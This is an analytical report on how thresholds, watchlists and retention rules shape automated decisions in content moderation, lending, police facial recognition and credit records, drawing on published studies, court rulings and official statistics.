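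Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates precision by having people check samples of the content it has acted on. The measure therefore can't detect harmful posts that the company missed, and a platform could score close to 100% by removing only the most blatant ones. For missed content, Meta publishes prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules. It reported little change in most categories, but violent and graphic content on Facebook roughly tripled:

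| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and its work to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Its work to reduce mistakes (second quarter), then mainly new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples (third quarter) |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to its detection software |
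| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The figures for late 2025 come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta attributed at least part of the rise in the first half of 2025 to its effort to remove fewer harmless posts, as one would expect from the cost formula. Its later explanations don't involve higher thresholds. By mid-2026, about one view in 500 was of violent or graphic content that broke the rules, and it isn't clear from Meta's figures how much of that was due to the higher thresholds.

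### Why before-and-after figures can't settle the cause

Comparing 2024 with 2025 can't isolate the effect of the thresholds, because Meta made many other changes at the same time. For example, it loosened its rules on hateful conduct, so posts that the new rules allow no longer count as missed violations. The digital rights group SMEX (2025) therefore argued that the stable figures in Meta's first report of 2025 probably did not reflect what was happening on its platforms.

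The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tried to measure the effect from outside by collecting nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives in the six months before and after the change. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026) reports that threats of violence rose from 1,800 to 7,600, targeted hate from 6,900 to more than 30,000, and bullying from 15,700 to 39,900.

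But the number of comments in the sample also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, after Meta began recommending more political content. Per 1,000 comments, threats rose from 0.8 to 1.4 and targeted hate from 3.1 to 5.4, while bullying stayed at 7.1. The fourfold rise in the number of threats is what matters to a politician reading the comments, but these rates, which rose much less, are a better guide to whether weaker filtering caused it.

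Even the rise in the rates has several possible causes. Donald Trump returned to the White House in the same month, and Meta's new recommendations may have shown politicians' posts to angrier people. The researchers also labeled the comments using language models, which were about 79% accurate. Meta questioned the study's conclusions and said the prevalence of hate speech had been stable throughout 2025.

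A platform could isolate the effect of a threshold by running two at once on randomly chosen groups of users, because an election or a war would affect both groups alike. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) used this design in two trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Filtering changed how much offensive content users saw, but not how they behaved. If the same is true on Facebook, a higher threshold for removal would leave more abuse visible without leading people to write more of it.

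### Five lending rules for one credit score

In lending, researchers can hold the model fixed and vary only the threshold, because they have records of how past borrowers with each score behaved. A credit agency usually supplies the score and the lender sets the threshold, but under an EU ruling the agency can count as the decision-maker when the lender relies heavily on its score.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, ranging from 300 to 850, with higher scores for safer borrowers. The researchers counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the next 18 to 24 months. Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for a loan at the best rates. That score corresponded to an 18% default rate on this broad measure and about 2% on an individual new loan. The researchers took 18%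 as the lender's break-even point. By the cost formula, a bad loan is then 82/18, or about 4.6, times as costly as a wrongful refusal.

They calculated the most profitable thresholds for Asian, Black, Hispanic and White borrowers under five rules:

| Rule | What the lender must do | Share of maximum profit kept |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Use the most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
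| Race-blind | Use one threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Lend to the same share of each group's reliable borrowers | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Do the same for reliable borrowers and also for defaulters | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Lend to the same share of each group | 69.8% |

Under the first two rules, Black people who would not have defaulted had a much harder time getting a loan than other reliable borrowers, but under demographic parity they had an easier time. The score was the same under every rule, so which reliable borrowers the lender turned away depended only on the choice of rule.

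The race-blind rule costs the lender almost nothing and leaves most of the gap in place. Equal opportunity costs it 7% of its profit, less than a quarter of what demographic parity costs. Equalised odds costs more than equal opportunity because the score predicts default best for White people, but the lender's decisions can be no more accurate for them than for the group the score predicts worst. The lender meets this requirement partly by lending at random to some applicants in a middle range of scores.

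Hardt and colleagues defend equal opportunity partly because it gives lenders an incentive to predict repayment better. Under a race-blind threshold, the reliable members of a badly predicted group bear the burden of the poor predictions, even though they have no way to make the score more accurate. Equal opportunity shifts that burden to the lender, which is able to improve the score.

The profit figures assume a simplified lender and rely on old data. A real lender could charge riskier applicants more instead of refusing them. The researchers also warn that a lender can fail their tests without being unfair. A score that uses a stand-in for race and a score that uses income, which may predict repayment, could both produce the same pattern of scores, races and defaults.

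### When a looser threshold hurts borrowers

Giving more loans to a disadvantaged group may not leave the group better off, because a default hurts the borrower too. Suppose repaying a loan adds 50 points to a person's credit score and defaulting takes away 150. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above 75%. The lender, which earns 5 if a loan is repaid and loses 45 if it isn't, requires 90%. Applicants between 75% and 90% would gain on average from loans that the lender refuses, while those below 75% would lose on average.

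In a hypothetical group of 100 applicants, 20 have a 95% chance of repaying, 30 have an 80% chance and 50 have a 55% chance. If the lender follows its own interest and lends only to the first 20, the group's average score rises by 8 points. If it also lends to the next 30, the average rises by 11 points instead. If it lends to all 100, the average falls by 9 points.

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) proves general results of this kind, assuming, as in the example, that the lender's break-even chance of repayment is higher than the borrower's. A lender that maximises profit then never lowers a group's average score. But a lender that must lend to equal shares of two groups can lower the disadvantaged group's average score, especially if that group is small. The lender earns most of its money from the larger group, so it stays near its preferred share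 of loans there and raises the smaller group's share to match.

Equal opportunity can overshoot in the same way. For some score distributions it undershoots instead, giving the disadvantaged group fewer loans than a profit-maximising lender would. Liu and colleagues find that neither rule is better in every setting.

These results show what can happen, but not how often it does. The basic model also treats refusal as harmless, although a person who can't borrow to repair a car may lose a job. If refusal does as much harm as losing 20 points, the chance of repayment at which the borrower in the example breaks even falls from 75% to 65%, and looser lending looks better. The paper mentions that its model can include this harm. It also shows that lenders lend too little to a group whose scores they underestimate, which makes a fairness rule more likely to help.

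As an alternative, Liu and colleagues suggest setting the threshold to raise the disadvantaged group's average score as much as possible without losing more than a fixed amount of profit. This targets borrowers' welfare more directly, but the lender needs a good forecast of how loans will affect them.

### The search for a less discriminatory threshold

Most of the rules that Hardt and colleagues tested need a separate threshold for each race, and a US lender that set thresholds by race would risk liability for intentional discrimination. Lenders instead look for a single threshold, or a different model, that narrows the gap between groups. To compare thresholds, a lender can score past applications and calculate each group's approval rate and the expected profit at each threshold. Lenders generally may not ask about race for most loans other than mortgages, so they estimate it from surnames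 and addresses.

The lender can move its threshold slightly without losing much profit, because loans near the break-even point earn or lose little. In the earlier example, a borrower with a 5% chance of default earns the lender 2.5 on average, and one with an 11% chance loses it 0.5. Moving the threshold from 10% to 11% would add only loans that lose 0.5 or less on average. Whether the move narrows the gap between groups depends on how many applicants from each group have a chance of default between 10% and 11%.

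Much of the legal pressure on lenders to search for less discriminatory thresholds has come from the doctrine of disparate impact. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026), by the consumer-law organisation NCLC, describes this as liability for practices that are neutral on their face but adversely affect people in a protected group. A lender facing such a claim may have to justify its threshold, and can still lose if a less discriminatory one would have served its purpose.

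Federal support for disparate-impact claims has shrunk. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule, effective 21 July, under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise such claims. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the bureau had never taken this position and that most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement.

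Lenders can't safely stop comparing thresholds, because disparate-impact liability survives under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, as Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) points out. A mortgage lender therefore still has a federal reason to compare them, while a credit card company's legal reasons now come mainly from state law. It is also unclear whether the courts will accept the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

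### What no threshold can fix

No threshold can separate good borrowers from bad ones if the model gives them the same score. Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants would repay, but the model gives all 100 a 20% chance of default. A threshold of 10% would make the lender refuse everyone, including the 80 who would repay, while at 25% it would lend to everyone and lose 5 per loan on average.

A better model might use rent payments to identify 60 of these people as having a 95% chance of repaying. The lender could then keep its 10% threshold, lend to those 60 at a profit and reach about 57 of the 80 good borrowers. The quality of the score depends partly on the records used to calculate it, including how long a missed payment stays on file.

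Hardt and colleagues accept this objection. The credit score in their data predicted default less well for minority groups than for White people, and they recommend adjusting thresholds only when a lender can no longer invest in better data. They did not test another score, so their study doesn't show whether changing the threshold would help more wrongly refused borrowers than changing the model would.

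Meta's recent figures also suggest that a better model can catch more prohibited material without the rise in wrongful removals that normally comes with lowering a threshold. Between late 2025 and mid-2026, the share of Facebook views that went to nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits large language models, which it used to close gaps in its enforcement. Facebook's overall precision was about 91% in mid-2026, close to the more than 90% reported for the third quarter of 2025. The similar precision favours Meta's explanation over a lower threshold on the old classifier, although this is another before-and-after comparison, and a figure for all removals could hide a change in one category.

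## Deciding who goes on the list

Whatever the threshold, the software can only match people with somebody on the list, so whoever draws up the list decides whom the system can find. Their choices also affect how often the system flags innocent passers-by, because each added photograph is another face that a passer-by might resemble.

### How list size affects wrong matches

Let *q* be the chance that a passer-by who is not on the list reaches the threshold score when the software compares them with one photograph on the list. If the list holds *N* photographs, the chance of at least one wrong match is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. When *Nq* is far below 1, this is about *Nq*, so doubling the list roughly doubles the chance of a wrong match.

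The National Physical Laboratory used this rule to calculate its figure of one wrong match per 6,000 people, for a list of 10,000 and a threshold of 0.6. Mansfield tested a list of 178,000 instead, and 12 of about 4,000 walks by unlisted volunteers produced a wrong match. That is 0.3% of walks, or one error in roughly 59 million comparisons. Multiplying that last rate by 10,000 gives 0.017%, or 1 in 6,000. Because the figure came from the rule, it isn't independent evidence for it.

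Real deployments are a better check on the rule. On 12 February 2026 the Metropolitan Police set up cameras at Oxford Circus with 17,282 entries on the list and a threshold of 0.64. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) reports an estimated 41,000 faces and nine alerts, all correct. The rule predicts about 12 wrong alerts at a threshold of 0.6 (17,282 × 41,000 ÷ 59 million).

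The laboratory had no wrong matches at 0.64 even with its much longer list, so a day without false alerts at Oxford Circus is no surprise. But zero errors in 4,000 walks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.075%, which would have meant around three false alerts that day. One day can't settle much, but the force's entries for January to mid-October 2026 cover about 4.6 million faces, all scanned at 0.64 with lists of roughly 15,000 to 19,000. They record 17 false alerts, whereas the rule predicts about 1,400 for that many faces at 0.6. The force marks another 50 or so alerts as true but unconfirmed, and even if all of those were wrong, the total would be below 70.

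These predictions assume that the force's photographs are about as clear as the laboratory's, that the ethnic mix of the list and the crowd is similar, and that nearly all the faces belong to people who are not on the list. The error rate at 0.6 comes from only seven volunteers, so it could easily be off by a factor of two. It is also an average, and individuals can differ from it. In the laboratory's searches of still images, one volunteer scored above 0.6 against five different strangers, and the laboratory never found out why.

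The mix of people on a list can matter as much as its length. At a threshold of 0.56, Mansfield estimated one wrong alert for every 920 Black women who passed by, assuming a list of 10,000 people with the ethnic mix of London arrests. With a list of 1,000 that matched the ethnic mix of arrests in South Wales, the estimate fell below 1 in 100,000. The shorter list accounts for a tenfold drop, and the small share of Black women on the Welsh list accounts for the rest, which is more than another tenfold. For White men the estimate fell much less, from 1 in 5,800 to 1 in 32,000.

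London's lists have grown. When the force announced regular use of the cameras in 2020, each list was to hold up to 2,500 people suspected mostly of serious violence, gun and knife crime and child sexual exploitation, as the journalist Thompson (2020) reported in *MPS announces operational use of live facial recognition*. The Oxford Circus list was seven times that limit, which by itself would have made a wrong alert seven times as likely for each passer-by.

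Wrong alerts became much rarer instead, because the model and the threshold changed too. Older versions of the software gave a false alert for about 0.1% of passers-by with lists of 2,000 to 4,000. The version tested in 2022 made perhaps a twentieth as many errors per comparison, although the earlier trials may have used different thresholds. The rate on London's streets at a threshold of 0.64 was about one-eightieth of the laboratory's rate at 0.6, but this comparison is rough because it mixes test and street conditions. Still, the growth of the list in London seems to have mattered less than either the better model or the higher threshold.

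### Ten false alerts, counted two ways

In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned 3,147,436 faces and got 2,077 alerts, 10 of which were false. That is about 1 false alert in 315,000 faces scanned, or 1 in 208 alerts. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) divides by everyone who passes the cameras, but an officer deciding whether to believe an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are false. The South East Londoner reports that this share fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025.

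The police guideline of at most one false alert per 1,000 passers-by would have allowed the force more than 3,100 false alerts that year, 50% more than its number of true alerts. This limit is so loose that a force could make its list far longer without breaking it.

Eight of the ten people were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force said that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was not statistically significant. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group that campaigns against the cameras, called the proportion disturbing.

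Ten cases are few, but they are enough to reveal a large imbalance. If 30% of the people passing the cameras were Black and errors were equally likely for everyone, the chance that eight or more of the ten would be Black is about 1 in 600. That chance reaches 5%, the usual cut-off for statistical significance, only if about half of the passers-by were Black. Roughly one Londoner in seven is Black, but the share near the cameras is probably higher, since more than half of the force's deployments in 2024 were in areas with a higher proportion of Black residents, according to a statement published by the London Assembly. To defend its claim, the force would need to show who walks past its cameras or explain what other comparison it made.

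A real imbalance wouldn't prove that the algorithm was at fault, though. Most wrong matches are between people of the same group, so the police put Black passers-by at greater risk when they choose a list with many Black people on it or a camera location in a neighbourhood where many Black people live.

The harm from these ten alerts was limited. Officers did not stop four of the people, spoke to the other six for under five minutes each, and arrested none of the ten.

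### Whom the police may list

At a threshold of 0.6, adding one photograph to the Oxford Circus list would cause a wrong alert on about one day in 1,400. If the wanted person is less likely than that to walk past on a given day, the entry will produce more wrong alerts than right ones. At the error rate recorded in 2026, about one in 5 billion comparisons, the break-even chance is only 1 in 120,000. So a strict threshold removes most of the statistical case for a short list, and it matters more what happens to the people on the list when the system correctly recognises them.

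National guidance from the College of Policing lets forces list people wanted by the courts, people suspected of an offence or of being about to commit one, and people whose bail or court order bars them from the place. Forces may also list missing people at increased risk, and anyone who presents a risk of harm to themselves or others. That last category is wide, and the harm can be financial. The authorising officer has to be satisfied that finding the person this way is necessary and proportionate.

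In exceptional cases, a force may also list victims, witnesses and close associates of wanted people. The college gives the example of a gang knife attack in which the only CCTV footage shows the faces of bystanders but not of the attackers. Police could put the bystanders on a list to find and question them. These people may have chosen to avoid the police, so the guidance requires a written case for listing each one. It also suggests marking them separately so that officers don't treat a witness as a suspect.

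Many correct alerts do not lead to an arrest. The Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests from 2,067 correct alerts in the year of the ten false alerts. At Oxford Circus, the nine correct alerts led to two arrests and one other outcome, and police took no action on the other six. Big Brother Watch objects that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest, and the figures support this objection.

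The force would say that this is partly intended. Its lists include people under court orders, so that officers can stop them and check that they are complying. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) describes a registered sex offender in Lewisham who was listed because of such an order. Officers found that he had breached it by hiding his browsing history, and he went to prison. At that year's Notting Hill Carnival, they stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach. As far as the police could tell, the other 27 had done nothing wrong that day. Whether stopping them was justified depends on how much harm such checks prevent. The false alert rate doesn't measure that, since none of these alerts was false.

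Lists also differ in how closely they are tailored to the location. British Transport Police (2026) normally restrict theirs to people with some likelihood of passing through the area. The Metropolitan Police's lists look more like one list for the whole of London. On 12 February its list for Walworth Road had 17,273 entries, nine fewer than the one for Oxford Circus, and on 31 March its lists for Dagenham and Seven Sisters Road both had 17,895. Such similar lengths don't prove that the names were the same, but they would be unlikely if staff had built each list separately for its location.

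The choice of photograph also matters. The college tells forces to use the most recent suitable picture and to take particular care with children under 13, who are harder to recognise and to tell apart. Most pictures come from custody records, some of which police have kept for too long. The authorising officer must approve any photograph from outside the police, such as one from a private company. The laboratory left about 2,000 of its 180,000 custody photographs off its test list because the software rejected them at its default settings. The laboratory could have relaxed the settings to include them, but poor pictures had tended to cause false alerts in earlier deployments.

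Listing someone can harm people who merely look like them. In February 2024, cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson with his brother, whom police had listed while the brother was on bail. Officers threatened Thompson with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. Multiplying list size by an average error rate badly understates the risk for someone like Thompson, because a brother is far more likely than a random stranger to get a high match score. Thompson may face the same risk each time he passes a camera while his brother is on the list.

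If staff leave somebody off the list who belongs on it, the harm falls on that person's victims. At the 2025 carnival, police used the cameras to find a man the courts had wanted for nearly ten years for harassing a woman. If he had not been on the list, the system would not have flagged him. Published accuracy figures would not reveal this mistake, because testers measure missed matches using volunteers they have put on a list.

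### What the courts have required

The English and Welsh courts have mainly considered how freely officers can choose whom to look for and where. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in favour of Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man who had challenged South Wales Police. *AI and Policing*, a post on the legal blog Panopticon by a barrister whose colleagues later acted for the Metropolitan Police, summarises the ruling. South Wales Police's policy did not explain where the force would use the cameras or whom it would look for, so officers could decide arbitrarily. This breached the right to a private life, which the police may interfere with only "in accordance with the law". The force's categories of people to look for included those about whom it wanted intelligence, which could mean almost anyone. The court also found that the force had not taken reasonable steps to check its software for racial or sex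 bias.

The Metropolitan Police had the Bridges judgment as guidance when it revised its own policy in September 2024. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, argued that the policy still left officers too much discretion. The High Court rejected their claim on 21 April 2026. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) describes three permitted uses: hotspots for crime or missing people, the protection of major events and important infrastructure, and cases where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will be in a particular place.

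The law lecturer Page (2026) explains in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the list for crime hotspots is limited to five categories of people, defined by types of offence or court order. To choose the hotspots, the force divides London into hexagons, scores each one on three years of crime data and picks the top quarter in each local command's area. A quarter of the hexagons therefore qualify even in the areas with the least crime.

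The force also relies on "operational experience" to choose hotspots. The claimants thought this was too subjective, but the judges took it to mean the force's collective, evidence-based knowledge rather than one officer's hunch. The claimants also argued that parts of the policy, taken alone, could justify cameras in more than half of London. The judges replied that a broad power can be lawful if the rules around it prevent arbitrary decisions, and they thought these rules did so when read together.

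The claimants kept their case narrow, so the ruling leaves a lot undecided. They did not argue that the lists were disproportionate or bring a claim under the public sector equality duty, one of the grounds on which Bridges had won. The judges accepted that the force may have used the same list in two places, but said this concerned how it applied the policy rather than whether the policy was lawful. They also declined to consider permanent cameras, which they regarded as speculative.

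Permanent cameras soon went from speculation to a police plan. Police Professional's *MPS plans static LFR rollout in the West End* reports that the force is extending a trial of fixed cameras in Croydon. During the trial, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras, one set off a false alert, and police made 173 arrests. The London Assembly's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a motion passed in July by 14 votes to 3, cited the High Court's ruling in support of the technology. Thompson has said he intends to appeal, and Big Brother Watch was raising money for the appeal by the end of April.

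### Rite Aid's list of suspected shoplifters

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid ran a list with hardly any of these controls, according to a December 2023 complaint by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator. From 2012 to 2020, the company used face recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. With two contractors, it built a database of tens of thousands of people. The commission alleged that Rite Aid told security staff to enrol as many people as possible. Many pictures were poor shots from shop cameras or employees' phones, and a few came from news stories.

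The software sent alerts to employees' phones, and staff then followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police. The commission counted thousands of false matches. In one case employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid also used the system disproportionately in areas where White people were not the largest group. These areas had about 20% of its shops but about 60% of the shops with face recognition.

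One entry on the list set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 shops from New York to Seattle. No one person could have visited all those shops in that time, so many of the alerts must have been false. In the earlier formula, *q* for that picture must have been vastly higher than for an ordinary one, so a single bad photograph did as much damage as a very large number of good ones. Rite Aid could have caught this without knowing anything about the model, by counting the alerts for each entry every week and removing any entry that kept matching customers in several cities at once.

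The settlement barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. The company also had to delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them. If it returned to biometric security systems, it would have to tell people when it enrolled them, investigate their complaints and stop using any system whose risks it could not control. Rite Aid said it disagreed with the allegations and had ended the programme years earlier. Because it settled, no court tested the allegations. The ban covered any supplier's software, so Rite Aid could not have avoided it by buying a better model.

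### Lists that exempt people or let them in

Being on a list can also be a privilege. Meta's cross-check programme gave posts by selected users, including politicians, celebrities and business partners, extra review before Meta enforced its rules against them. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the programme had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. When its normal process found a violation, Meta removed an ordinary user's post immediately but usually left a listed user's post up until more senior reviewers had looked at it. This took more than five days on average, according to the Oversight Board's 2022 opinion on the programme.

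Wrongly adding a user to the list harms the people that user attacks. The Journal described a football star who in 2019 posted intimate pictures of a woman who had accused him of rape, an accusation he denied. About 56 million people saw the pictures before Meta took them down. Wrongly leaving a user off, such as a little-known journalist reporting from a war, harms that user when Meta removes legitimate posts by mistake.

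Meta argued in its defence that mistakes about prominent people do more damage because more people want to read their posts. A larger audience does increase the harm of a wrongful removal, *W* in the earlier threshold formula, but it also increases *M*, the harm of leaving a harmful post up. If both grow in proportion to the audience, the right threshold stays the same. A large audience is therefore a good reason to review a post quickly and carefully, but not to leave it up for five days in the meantime.

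The Board concluded that the programme mainly served Meta's business interests, despite the company's claim that it protected human rights. It recommended separate lists for commercial partners and for people whose speech matters to the public, with published criteria for joining. It also wanted Meta to hide posts with serious violations while reviewers considered them. Meta agreed to most of the recommendations at least in part.

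Some AI developers now use lists to decide who may use a model. A model that is very good at finding flaws in software can help people repair the software or break into it. In April 2026 Anthropic therefore offered Claude Mythos Preview only to a group of large technology companies and several dozen other organisations that maintain important software. In February OpenAI had begun offering fuller access to its models' cyber abilities to security workers who verified their identity. Anthropic's approach is easier to supervise, while OpenAI's can reach independent researchers.

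If the developer puts an attacker or a careless partner on the list, they could use the model to break into software that millions of people depend on, harming people who have never heard of the list. The harm from wrongly leaving someone off is harder to see. If the developer turns away a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used piece of code, flaws in it may go unfixed until an attacker finds them with another model. A list drawn mainly from large companies is likely to miss such volunteers, because they have little money and nobody whose job is to apply.

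The developer also has to decide how long to limit access to those on the list. The limit gives defenders a head start, which is most useful while no comparable model is available elsewhere. Once attackers can get similar abilities from another supplier, keeping a careful defender off the list does little to protect anyone.

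## Deciding how long records are kept

A person put on a list of debtors or suspects usually stays on it until a rule requires their removal or a member of staff takes them off. A *retention rule* sets how long an organisation keeps a record and can use it. An old record may keep affecting decisions about the person it describes, as when a bank refuses a loan because of a debt from years ago. A search can also match the record by mistake. These are reasons to delete records early, but deletion can destroy evidence that somebody needs to prove a mistake or uncover abuse.

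The clearest evidence of how old records affect people comes from credit files, because governments sometimes change how long a default stays visible while lenders keep judging applicants in much the same way.

### A few extra months on file in Sweden

When someone in Sweden fails to pay a debt, the credit registry records an arrear and puts a non-payment flag at the top of the person's report. The law sets the retention period for each arrear at three years. Until October 2003, the registry cleared expired arrears only once a year, on 31 December, so an arrear recorded in February stayed visible for almost four years and one recorded in December for just over three. A computer upgrade then let the registry delete each arrear exactly three years after recording it.

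Bos, Breza and Liberman (2016), in *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, used this change to measure the harm from keeping a record longer. They compared people who defaulted in 2000 with people who defaulted in 2001. Both groups had defaulted before the government announced the change, so nobody could have timed a default to benefit from it. The table shows the average number of months the flag stayed up beyond the three years.

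| Year of default | Defaulted February–May | Defaulted August–November |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 2001 | 0 | 0 |

The change therefore spared early defaulters six months of the flag and late defaulters half a month, a difference of 5.5 months. Comparing early with late defaulters removes the effect of anything, such as a recession, that affected everyone who defaulted in a given year. The comparison between the two years removes any lasting difference between people who default in spring and those who default in autumn. The researchers then looked at how each person's work and pay changed once the flag had gone.

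Losing the flag 5.5 months sooner raised the share of people who worked the whole year by 2.8 percentage points, from a base of 43%. Wages rose by about $480 a year on average, which the researchers scale up to a loss of roughly $1,000, or about 7% of these people's earnings, for each extra year the flag is visible. The version Bos and colleagues published in 2018 gives the same figure for wages but reports a 3 percentage point loss of employment for an extra year, about half as much per month.

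Three checks support the design. Before the deletions, the employment gap between early and late defaulters changed in the same way in both groups. A dummy comparison of 2001 with 2002, when the rule was the same for everyone, found no effect. People whose records were deleted seven months earlier gained more than those whose records were deleted three months earlier.

Borrowing rose too, but only by about a quarter as much as wages, and Bos and colleagues think that employers caused most of the harm. About 15% of inquiries to the registry were background checks on job applicants. Banks could see how many arrears a person had, while employers saw only the flag, so one unpaid phone bill looked the same to them as ten. After deletion, borrowing rose only for people with many arrears, but employment rose by about the same amount whether people had many or few. Credit registries exist mainly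 to help lenders, so a registry that considered only lending when it chose a retention period would have missed most of the harm.

The sample limits how widely the result applies. It included 15,232 pawnshop customers who had defaulted and then gone 20 months without another arrear. They were poorer and less educated than most Swedes, and the effect on employment almost disappeared among those with more than 11 years of schooling. The study also can't show whether people whose flags were removed took jobs that others would have had. If some did, the increase in total employment was smaller than these figures suggest. Bos and colleagues mention a US study by Dobbie and others that found no effect on average employment when bankruptcy flags were removed, but those flags were seven to ten years old and may have mattered less by then.

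### Winners and losers in Chile

The Swedish researchers followed only people who had defaulted. Deleting records of defaults also affects people who have always paid, because a lender that can no longer tell the two groups apart has to treat them alike.

The lender from the earlier example refuses anyone with more than a 10% chance of default. Suppose that of 100 applicants who otherwise look the same, 70 have never defaulted and have a 5% chance of doing so, while 30 have defaulted before and have a 25% chance. If the lender can see the records of past defaults, it approves the 70. If the records have been deleted, every applicant appears to have an 11% chance of default, and the lender refuses all 100. If only 20 of the 100 had defaulted before, the average would be 9%, and deleting the records would get everyone a loan. Deletion can therefore help past defaulters or leave everyone without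 a loan, depending on how many past defaulters there are.

In 2012, Chile's government made credit bureaus stop reporting past defaults for 2.8 million people who had defaulted on fairly small amounts, about 67% of all borrowers in default, according to Zimmerman in *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information*. Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, worked out whose predicted risk would rise or fall once the records were gone. People who now looked safer borrowed 11.8% more, those who now looked riskier borrowed 6.4% less, and total borrowing fell by 3.5%. These figures imply that the riskier-looking group accounted for at least five times as much borrowing as the safer-looking group.

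Predicted risk rose most for poorer borrowers with short credit histories who had not defaulted. A clean record was probably their best evidence that they would repay, and it lost its value when most defaulters had one too. Zimmerman, one of the researchers, says in Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People's Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* that restricting information often hurts the sort of people it is supposed to help.

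Liberman and colleagues also estimate that the deletion reduced the total benefit that borrowers and lenders got from credit. This estimate depends on a model of the loan market, although it held under several assumptions about how lenders set prices. The model covers only borrowing, so it would not count gains in employment like those in Sweden, which were worth much more to the people concerned than the extra credit.

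A smaller removal of records also had mixed results. In 2017, US credit bureaus removed all public records except bankruptcies from credit reports. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* finds that people who lost such a record became 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card within a year. Their card limits rose by 6%, and so did their card debt. Among people who had never had a public record, credit shifted away from the parts of the market where such records had been common.

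The results from Sweden and Chile don't really contradict each other. Sweden shortened retention by a few months for records that were already three years old, while Chile wiped most defaulters' records at once, including recent ones that presumably still predicted a good deal. Chile is also a less clean test of changing a setting alone, because lenders there had to predict risk from different data, and any lender that refitted its score to the remaining data also changed its model. Together, the two studies support trimming old records more than mass deletion, but they don't identify the right number of years. Bos and Nakamura (2014), in *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?*, note that almost every industrialised country limits retention but that the limits vary widely. Arrears disappear after three years in Sweden, and most negative entries disappear after seven in the United States.

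### The SCHUFA rulings

European courts have started to set some of these periods themselves. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, used to copy notices of debt discharge from the public insolvency register. A discharge frees an insolvent person from their remaining debts so they can start again. The register deleted each notice after six months, but SCHUFA kept its copy for three years, as the industry's code of conduct allowed.

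Two people went to court after SCHUFA refused to delete their notices. On 7 December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in joined cases C-26/22 and C-64/22 that a private agency may not keep these notices for longer than the public register does. German legislators had already weighed lenders' need for the information against the person's interest in a fresh start and settled on six months. After that, the person can demand deletion, whatever the code of conduct allows. SCHUFA had cut its own period to six months in spring 2023, while the cases were pending.

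The ruling did not settle how long agencies may keep records of ordinary debts that people pay late. In April 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne held that SCHUFA should have deleted a default as soon as the debtor paid, because Germany's public register of debtors drops an entry on proof of payment. The Federal Court of Justice overturned this decision in December 2025, reasoning that the register's rule does not bind an agency that gets its information from creditors. The court said an agency may start from the periods in the code of conduct, provided it considers the individual's circumstances. Under the code, a paid default normally stays on file for three years, or 18 months if the debtor paid within 100 days and has no other negative entries.

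The shorter period seems sensible. Someone who paid late is probably still a somewhat worse risk than someone who paid on time, so deleting the entry on the day of payment would lose useful information. But a flat three years would give debtors no reason to pay sooner, at least as far as their credit file is concerned.

### Police photographs of people never convicted

In England and Wales, an arrest is enough to put a person's photograph in the Police National Database. The photograph often stays there after the police drop the case or a court acquits the person. In 2012 the High Court ruled that the police policy on keeping photographs of unconvicted people was unlawful. In 2017 ministers recommended giving people without a conviction the right to request deletion, with a general presumption that the police would agree, according to the Home Office's *Government publishes Custody Image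 Review*.

A rule of this kind makes the person in the photograph responsible for requesting its deletion, though they may not know that the police still have it. Wilding and Milmo's 2023 investigation, *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*, includes an estimate that police forces were getting fewer than 5,300 deletion requests a year. According to Computer Weekly, the biometrics commissioner thought that year that the database probably held several million photographs unlawfully. At 5,300 a year, removing even one million would take about 190 years.

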